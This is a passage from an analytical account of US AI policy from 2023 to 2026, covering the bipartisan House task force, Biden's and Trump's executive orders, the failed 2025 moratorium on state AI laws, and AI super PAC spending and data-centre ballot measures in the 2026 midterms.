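The House effort started later, in February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up an AI task force. Its 24 members were split equally between the two parties, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The Republican Jay Obernolte chaired it, with the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair.

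The bipartisan House task force on AI was meant to detail the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). Its report, released on 17 December 2024, contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The members favoured letting existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors, which was closer to IBM's position at the 2023 hearing than to Altman's or Blumenthal's.

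The task force's report left the most divisive questions unresolved. It did not decide whether preemption should set a floor or a ceiling for state AI laws, and it recommended further study of existing rules. Nor did it propose a general liability rule for developers. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) complains that the task force "often spoke in broad generalities and left important details for later". R Street is a think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, so its objection was not that the report was too lenient on companies. The paper adds that disputes over preemption and liability had already helped defeat federal privacy legislation.

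The timing was bad too. The outgoing Congress had 17 days left, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) notes that Republicans were about to take control of both chambers and the White House.

### What became law

Members introduced well over a hundred AI bills in the Congress of 2023–2024. The AI measures that became law were mostly provisions in the annual defence bills, many of them about the Pentagon's own use of AI. Several other bills got through a committee and then lapsed when the Congress ended:

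| Bill | What it would have done | Outcome by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers access to computing power and data | Cleared committees in both chambers |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Cleared a Senate committee |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require transparency and risk assessment for high-impact AI systems | Cleared a Senate committee |
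| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates | Cleared a Senate committee |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require labels on political adverts made with AI | Cleared a Senate committee |
| Take It Down Act | Punish people who publish sexual deepfakes and make platforms remove them | Passed the Senate |

The bills failed for different reasons. The two election bills had Republican co-sponsors, including Hawley on the first, but other Republicans objected on free speech grounds when the Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to pass them without a recorded vote. The Future of AI Innovation Act led to a debate over what powers the institute should have, which R Street recalls as heated. The research bill seems to have had few opponents, but it got neither floor time nor a place in a larger package.

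The Take It Down Act shows what cross-party agreement could achieve on a narrow harm. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote it to address intimate images, including AI-generated fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. It makes publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule.

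The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in December 2024. House leaders put it into a year-end spending package, which collapsed after Donald Trump and Musk attacked it for reasons unrelated to the bill. The new Senate passed the bill again in February 2025, also by unanimous consent. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May.

The bill had identifiable victims, many of them teenage girls, and almost no member wanted to defend the people who made the images. Free speech groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material, but only two House members voted no. The law regulates people who publish the images and platforms that host them. It creates no new duty for companies to test the image generators they build, so Congress could pass it without settling any questions about frontier AI.

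### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while Congress was still holding forums. The order covered subjects from immigration to civil rights. Its rules for frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

The order applied to future models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was above outside estimates for any model then released. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected a model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second also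 had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

The order set a reporting rule for developers, which was roughly the least demanding part of what Altman had proposed in May. It did not require them to get a licence or the government's approval, or to withhold a model that did badly in tests.

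The government also created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The institute was announced around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release. These agreements were voluntary, and without a statute the institute could not require other companies to do the same.

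By then the order had become a party issue. The Republican platform of July 2024 gave a clear party cue by promising to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The objections went beyond the reporting rule because Biden had put safety testing in the same document as measures on equity and discrimination, and discrimination had already divided state legislators. A narrower order might have given Republicans less to attack, though Trump would have had good political reasons to cancel a Biden order anyway.

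Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so its reporting duties lasted less than 15 months. Three days later he signed a replacement whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted by R Street).

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks included defending US companies against burdensome foreign rules and assessing rivals' AI systems. It remained responsible for making voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluating risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Testing for weapons risks was easier for a Republican administration to keep because it could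 describe the work as national security.

### Lack of time, avoidance or caution

Congress may have passed so little partly because it ran out of time to act on a real consensus. This explanation fits the Take It Down Act well, since the new Congress passed it once it took the bill up, and it may also fit the research bill. It does not fit licensing, because the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had been public for almost 16 months when the Congress ended and too few senators had committed to it. In May 2024, with more than seven months left, the lobbying firm ML Strategies (2024) already thought comprehensive AI legislation unlikely.

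The next Congress did not continue this work either. R Street compares the 2023 hearing with one Cruz chaired in May 2025, where the main subject was beating China. Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, now said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If a lack of floor time had been the only obstacle to licensing, support for it should have been easier to find in 2025.

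A less flattering explanation is that the two parties agreed to study AI so that they could avoid choosing between their members' demands. The Senate roadmap supports this. It named a sum of $32 billion a year, but on liability it only asked committees to consider whether standards were needed. This outcome was likely because a group that publishes only what all its members accept will leave out whatever they dispute, which is usually who has to pay or obey. The result resembles the pseudo-consensus in the states, except that in Congress the parties mostly agreed on reports instead of weak laws. This explanation does not fit Blumenthal and Hawley, who did choose, or the sponsors of the election bills.

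On a more charitable view, Congress was sensibly cautious about a technology few people understood. Durbin told the 2023 hearing that the Senate was designed to "slow things down", and experts had not agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group admitted that tests might be inadequate and that artificial general intelligence had no agreed definition. A licensing law written in 2023 could easily have set the wrong threshold, or protected the largest companies from smaller rivals, as Marcus warned.

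These are decent arguments against licensing but much weaker ones against reporting. Legislators who do not understand a technology have all the more reason to make its developers share their test results, and a reporting duty is easy to change later. Biden's order already required developers to share these results when the working group published its roadmap. The four senators did not propose putting that duty into a statute, which would have kept it in force after January 2025 unless Congress repealed it.

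## The attempt to suspend state AI laws, 2025

States were passing laws on AI while Congress was publishing reports on it. In 2025, Republican leaders in Washington tried to suspend those laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the attempt by 99 votes to 1, but the 99 senators disagreed about what the rules for AI should be, and some had wanted a suspension.

### From the House to the Senate

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had proposed the moratorium and quickly won over party leaders and the White House. IAPP reports that he later admitted that "we didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've".

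Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She called the moratorium "a violation of state rights" and said she would have voted no, according to The Dispatch. If she had, the bill would have lost by 214 to 215, unless leaders had found another vote.

Because the bill went through reconciliation, the Senate's 53 Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. But every provision in a reconciliation bill must be closely connected to the federal budget, and a ban on state laws by itself neither raises nor spends money. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, published a version that tied the moratorium to $500 million of new money for a federal broadband programme, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports.

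The Senate version made the moratorium much weaker, because the only penalty for states that regulated AI was losing access to the new $500 million fund (Insurance Journal, 2025). Shared equally among 50 states, that is $10 million each, which California could easily have done without.

### The failed compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium would undo state laws protecting children and performers. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, which the Congressional Record prints in full. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety or the protection of a person's name, voice and likeness. It also exempted laws that removed obstacles to using AI, but not laws that specifically required developers to test or document their models.

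To be exempt, a law still had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could therefore argue that a child-safety law did not qualify because it cost too much to follow. After 130 organisations pointed this out in a letter, Blackburn asked Cruz to remove the phrase. He refused, and she abandoned the deal.

Under the compromise, if a state took the new money and then broke the pause, the federal government could take back "grant funds" awarded to that state, and the text did not limit this to the new money. Axios (2025) reports that some Republican senators worried the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk.

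Cruz withdrew the compromise on the Senate floor, complaining that "in this body, your word is your currency". He said that Trump had called the deal terrific and that it would have passed easily. He said its enemies included the Chinese government, Democratic politicians such as Governor Gavin Newsom of California, and groups that wanted states to "mandate woke AI". He did not mention that Republican governors also opposed the moratorium.

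### Amendment 2814

The Senate then approved Blackburn's amendment 2814, co-sponsored by the Democrat Maria Cantwell, which read in full "Strike section 40012". Because Cruz had withdrawn the five-year version of the moratorium, the amendment removed the ten-year one. The Congressional Record lists the vote, roll call 363, under 30 June, when the sitting began, but it took place at about 4.30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

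The result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz had suggested a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, because he recognised that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn insisted on a roll call. By then the moratorium was obviously going to lose, and few senators had reason to go on record in its favour, so even Cruz voted to remove it.

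The real margin was probably small. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium. Among Republicans, Blackburn, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski sponsored the amendment to remove it, and Josh Hawley was one of the moratorium's loudest critics. If only those four Republicans had joined the Democrats, the vote would have been 51 to 49. If Blackburn had stuck with the compromise and the other three had opposed it, the Senate would have split 50–50 and Vice President J.D. Vance could have saved the moratorium. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, but this rough count suggests that one phrase about burdens may have decided the outcome.

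Party division therefore worked against the deregulators. They had chosen a procedure that needed no Democratic votes, but because no Democrats supported them, they could lose only three Republican votes and still win.

### The opponents' reasons

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. They praised the rest of the bill but warned, in a letter quoted by News From The States, that this part "threatens to undo all the work states have done". Sanders had been Trump's press secretary, so Republican senators could side with her without appearing to join the Democrats. After the vote she wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" (The Markup, 2025).

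A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, as did 260 state legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium, helped to organise the legislators. PBS reports appeals from parents whose children had died after suffering harm online. Cantwell argued that Congress should not override good state consumer protection laws.

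The senators who voted to remove the moratorium had very different views about what should happen next:

| Senator who voted to remove it | View of a moratorium | What the senator wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell (Democrat) | It would override consumer protection laws | A new federal framework |
| Blackburn (Republican) | Unacceptable until Congress protects children and creators | Federal laws on child safety and privacy that could then displace state laws |
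| Hawley (Republican) | Opposed it, with warnings about mass job losses | Strict rules, including the licensing and lawsuits he proposed in 2023 |
| Lummis (Republican) | A mistake | A national minimum that states could exceed |
| Young (Republican) | A useful way to force Congress to act, ideally lasting only until Trump's term ended | Federal standards |
| Cruz (Republican) | Its main supporter in the Senate | A light touch, with another attempt later |

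Senators could vote to remove the moratorium for different reasons, but passing a federal law would require at least 60 of them to agree on the same duties, regulator and treatment of state laws. A single bill could not contain both Hawley's licensing and Cruz's light-touch approach. Even Blackburn and Cynthia Lummis, who both defended state laws, disagreed about preemption. Blackburn would let a strong enough federal law replace state protections, while Lummis wanted states to remain free to add to it.

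Blackburn's speech also shows how low trust can block a deal. She told the Senate that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology" and listed bills it had failed to pass. The moratorium asked senators to give up state laws immediately in return for a federal law that nobody had written. Senators who doubted that it would follow had good reason to refuse, even if they preferred one national rule to 50 state ones. According to IAPP, her change of mind angered leaders of both commerce committees and made her own child-safety bills less likely to advance.

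### The case for displacing state laws

An AI model is available nationwide from the day it goes online. If states demand different tests, disclosures and safeguards, a developer has to satisfy them all, which in practice means following the rules of the strictest large state. People elsewhere then live under rules written by legislators they did not elect. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states largely to prevent this kind of problem, so the request for a national rule has a legitimate basis beyond industry self-interest.

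Complying with many different state laws is also harder for a firm with ten employees than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can hire lawyers in every state. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, told Semafor that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would make compliance "virtually impossible for startups". Firms that use AI have the same problem, and they far outnumber developers. If small companies give up, state laws meant to restrain the largest developers may protect them from competition.

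Tillis added that China does not regulate AI province by province, and compared state laws to putting "a little bit of water in our gas tank". Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, saw the moratorium as a temporary pause that would give Congress time to write something better.

The objection about small firms is persuasive for laws on hiring or insurance, which can affect any employer or insurer that uses AI, but weak for the new laws on frontier AI. California's law reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The figure of 1,200 also consists mostly of bills rather than enacted laws. Reason put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100 in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposals pending, and legislatures reject most bills. Supporters of the suspension offered these counts more readily than estimates of what the laws cost, so the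 size of that cost is hard to know.

A bigger problem with the argument for giving Congress time is that no state had a frontier safety law in force in 2023 or 2024, and Congress produced reports in those years but no frontier safety law of its own. The moratorium proposed in 2025 included no federal rules. A pause might have forced Congress to act, as Todd Young hoped, but companies content without rules would have had good reason to ask for an extension.

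### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republicans tried again in December 2025 to block state AI rules, by adding a ban to the annual defence policy bill. Congress almost always passes this bill, so members often use it to carry measures that would fail alone. The ban divided Republicans again, and its supporters failed to get it into the bill. Trump publicly backed them this time, but his support apparently persuaded few of the holdouts.

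On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relied mainly on lawsuits and money:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force.
- **Funding.** States with such laws would lose access to leftover federal broadband money, meaning funds not needed to build networks.
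- **Legislation.** White House advisers had to draft a federal law to displace state rules. Their draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure and on states' own purchase and use of AI.

The exemptions seem designed to answer conservatives like Blackburn, but they limited only what the advisers could propose to Congress. They did not protect child-safety laws from the task force.

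The attorney general set up the task force in a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. Its creation did not displace any state law. Displacing one takes a referral from the Commerce Department, a lawsuit and a court order, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

The federal government appears to have first tried to invalidate a state AI law under the new policy in April 2026, according to Proskauer (2026). Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the Justice Department asked to join the case. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's was the only state law that Trump's order had named.

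In a statement, the Justice Department mainly argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional racial and sexual disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument had little to do with 50 conflicting rules. Discrimination had already divided Colorado's legislators over insurance in 2021, and it gave a Republican administration grounds to challenge a law that few Republicans would defend. The party would have found it much harder to support a lawsuit against a child-safety law in Arkansas or Tennessee.

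Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a version based on notifying people, which the privacy group EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way when the federal government intervened, so it is hard to attribute the change to the order.

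In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal regulation implicitly displaces conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law. By the end of November 2026 neither this theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

### What the states did next

States kept legislating, and by July 2026 legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The laws most relevant to frontier AI come from two states that Democrats control. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's sets similar safety and transparency requirements, which take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a licence, so both are closer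 to the reporting duties in President Biden's cancelled order than to the licensing that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023.

Other states have mostly regulated uses of AI. Illinois regulates AI in recruitment and employment, and Tennessee protects singers' voices. Idaho and Nebraska, both run by Republicans, regulate conversational AI. A federal ban on state AI laws, written to stop California, would probably have blocked some of these too, which helps explain why so many Republicans outside Washington resisted it.

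Florida went furthest among Republican states. In June 2026 it became the first state to file a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company knowingly released an unsafe product. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, the state's attorney general asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. States can bring such suits under ordinary consumer law, so repealing AI statutes would not necessarily stop them.

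State officials have also found it harder to agree on rules than on resisting preemption. Forty attorneys general signed the letter against the moratorium. A bipartisan letter in September 2026 that again opposed preemption, but also called for mandatory safety testing, incident reporting and international coordination on the pace of AI development, had 26 signatories, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The drop is what one would expect if detailed demands reduce support, but it may have other causes, since the letters came 16 months apart and from different campaigns.

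### State laws as a substitute for national agreement

Some defenders of state laws see them as more than a stopgap, because states can test different rules, copy those that work and drop those that fail without waiting for federal agreement. One large state may be enough for frontier AI, because the few companies concerned are unlikely to give up the Californian market, and a safety plan published in California can be read anywhere. State laws also survive a change of president, unlike Biden's reporting rule, and Trump's order left California's law in force.

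The strongest reply is that states cannot do much of what governing frontier AI may require. They do not control exports of advanced chips, cannot make treaties, and lack the federal government's access to classified intelligence about weapons risks. A foreign government deciding whether to restrain its own developers needs a promise from the US federal government, and a California law that Congress could still override is a poor substitute. Colorado's retreat also shows that a state can weaken its own law under pressure from companies or the federal government.

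State and federal rules can do different jobs, however. A state can require a developer to disclose its safety plans while Congress debates licensing, and Congress could use those disclosures to judge whether stricter rules are needed. State laws can therefore reasonably substitute for a missing federal transparency law, but not for national control over dangerous systems or an agreement with China. Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. If those new laws divide along party lines, developers will push harder for preemption, and Republicans in Congress may find it easier to support than they did in 2025.

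## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

The 2025 fight over state AI laws mostly involved legislators, governors and lobbyists. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI had become a campaign issue. Two rival networks of super PACs together spent more than $110 million, and voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Politicians seeking cross-party agreement on AI now had to deal with both organised money and public attention.

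### Opinion by party

People can worry about AI without wanting the government to regulate it, or want regulation without trusting the government to do it well. The gap between the parties varies depending on which of these attitudes a survey measures.

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, when Pew surveyed 10,260 adults, Republicans were clearly more concerned than Democrats. By June 2025, when it surveyed 5,023, the two parties were equally concerned because concern had risen much more among Democrats.

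In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would prefer to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities in both parties chose to keep the rules.

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | November 2021 | 31% | 45% |
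| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | April–May 2025 | 88% | 79% |
| At least some trust in the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Spring 2025 | 36% | 54% |

Gallup did not specify what the rules would require or cost, so its result, like the show of hands at Schumer's first forum, is weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

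Democrats are usually keener on regulation than Republicans, but with Trump in the White House they had less trust than Republicans in the United States to regulate AI. This suggests that people were judging the administration more than the idea of regulation. One survey under one president can't prove that, but Pew found that the partisan gap in general trust in the federal government reversed when the presidency changed hands. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the share of Democrats who trusted the government to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 35 to 9 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 11 to 26 per cent.

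If trust in an AI regulator follows the same pattern, one party's supporters would distrust any federal agency, and which party that was would depend on who was president. The Trump administration would enforce any AI law that Democrats pass before January 2029, so some Democrats may prefer rules that courts or states can enforce without the administration.

The best way to measure the effect of a party cue on AI would be an experiment like Myrick's, with an AI proposal in place of a foreign crisis. Data centres offer a rougher test, because Trump promoted them loudly before the election and said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their own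 communities. Opposition was 76 per cent among Democrats, 67 per cent among independents and 52 per cent among Republicans.

About half of Republicans therefore disagreed with their own president on a subject he had often spoken about. The margin of error for Republicans alone is probably five or six points, so 52 per cent may not be a real majority. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, based on interviews with thousands of voters, also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area.

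The cue may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how large the 24-point gap between the parties would have been if Trump had said nothing. People may also resist a cue more easily when it is about their own electricity bill than when it is about testing a model they have never used.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* describes separate arms that support Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission). The non-profit Build American AI can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

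The largest known donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The network wants light federal regulation of AI development.

Its rival, Public First, began a few months later and wants stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with a Republican, Chris Stewart. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

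UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies preemption as a central dispute between AI-linked political groups. Both main networks get much of their money from people with a stake in AI companies, so the campaign was partly a contest within the AI industry.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
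| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races then uncalled | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had no real record on AI. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97 per cent chance of winning anyway and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would be expected to win even if its spending changed no votes. Public First's lower rate may only mean that it entered harder races.

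Money can still matter in a safe seat, however. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so a network could help choose the member in June and then claim an easy win in November. A better test of the network's influence is whether it changed the result of close primaries.

Most of the money went to primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them, roughly half of its total, and by Sledge's count the two networks together spent $50.7 million. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct election spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge thinks they retreated because the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future said primaries were a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. That is also plausible, since turnout is lower in primaries and a super PAC's money goes further. But the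 timing supports Sledge's explanation, because the networks pulled back after a New York primary that went badly for almost everyone involved.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. In 2026 he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Sledge estimates the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, while Rogelberg (2026) estimates $27 million.

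Bores lost on 23 June to another Democrat, Micah Lasher. This was an odd victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). On election night he publicly rebuked both AI companies for their interest in the seat.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and ended up within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supported Bores, and an unknown candidate with $15 million of outside support would probably have gained ground even without the attacks. But Public First might have spent much less if there had been no attacks, so it is not possible to separate the effect of the attacks from the effect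 of the outside support using one race.

Any attempt by Leading the Future to scare other legislators away from writing AI laws may have backfired. NDTV Profit reports that the Bores race mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Two legislators who wrote other state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

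In the final weeks, Leading the Future's allies took a larger risk in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a new linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million (just over $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit) to support the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. American Mission also supported losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina.

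Some candidates accepted the help but kept their own views. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries in the House races, called for federal guardrails. NDTV Profit suggests that money buys access more reliably than votes. Access can still be enough for a group that wants to weaken bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point when he said AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

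### Seats, ballot measures and exit polls

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate. On 4 November, with House results still coming in, Hashim (2026) thought they might reach 261 of the 435 seats there (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). The swing was so broad that almost any theme Democrats had campaigned on could appear to have helped them win.

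The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on data centres directly. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local contests counted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Other counts differ slightly; *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), for example, gives 44 of 45.

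Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Many of the Ohio results were lopsided. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives unofficial figures of 79 per cent for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury and 87 per cent for restrictions in Perry. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way.

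Measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already angry, so these towns were not a random sample of the country. The measures also varied. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that several covered only sites above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts of power demand, or applied for a limited period, such as 180 days.

Many people oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A vote to keep a data centre out of Sunbury is therefore weak evidence of whether the voter wants dangerous models tested before release.

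In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

That 56 per cent seems hard to reconcile with polls that asked people to name their most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that voters in a Gallup poll ranked the subject tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that the subject drove 1 per cent of votes.

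The two questions measure different things. An exit poll that asks about a list of issues lets people call every one a major factor, and many will do so for anything that bothers them. A question about the single most important issue records only each person's first choice. Someone who worries mainly about prices and a little about AI could answer both truthfully and be counted in both the 56 per cent and the 99.5 per cent. Neither question shows whether AI changed how anyone voted.

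### The claim that AI decided votes

The strongest case that Republicans lost the election because of AI is in Politico's post-election coverage. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. In Ohio and Texas, two hubs of data-centre construction, Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa used unease about the facilities to defeat a Republican senator and a Republican governor respectively. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said the party's message about beating China had failed in places where the party badly needed it to work.

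Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, was more sceptical both before and after election day. On 30 October it said the truth lay somewhere between AI safety groups' insistence that AI was moving votes and industry groups' dismissal of that claim. On 4 November Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

Hashim has the better evidence. The Politico argument relies on candidates who criticised technology companies and won, but Democrats won in most places that year, whatever they talked about. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Unlike a list of winners, a useful test would compare those candidates with similar Democrats who did not run such advertisements.

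In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured both opinions at the same time. Some people may have turned to the Democrats because they disliked data centres, while others may have already leaned Democratic and adopted the party's view of data centres. Respondents may also vote differently from how they answered in August.

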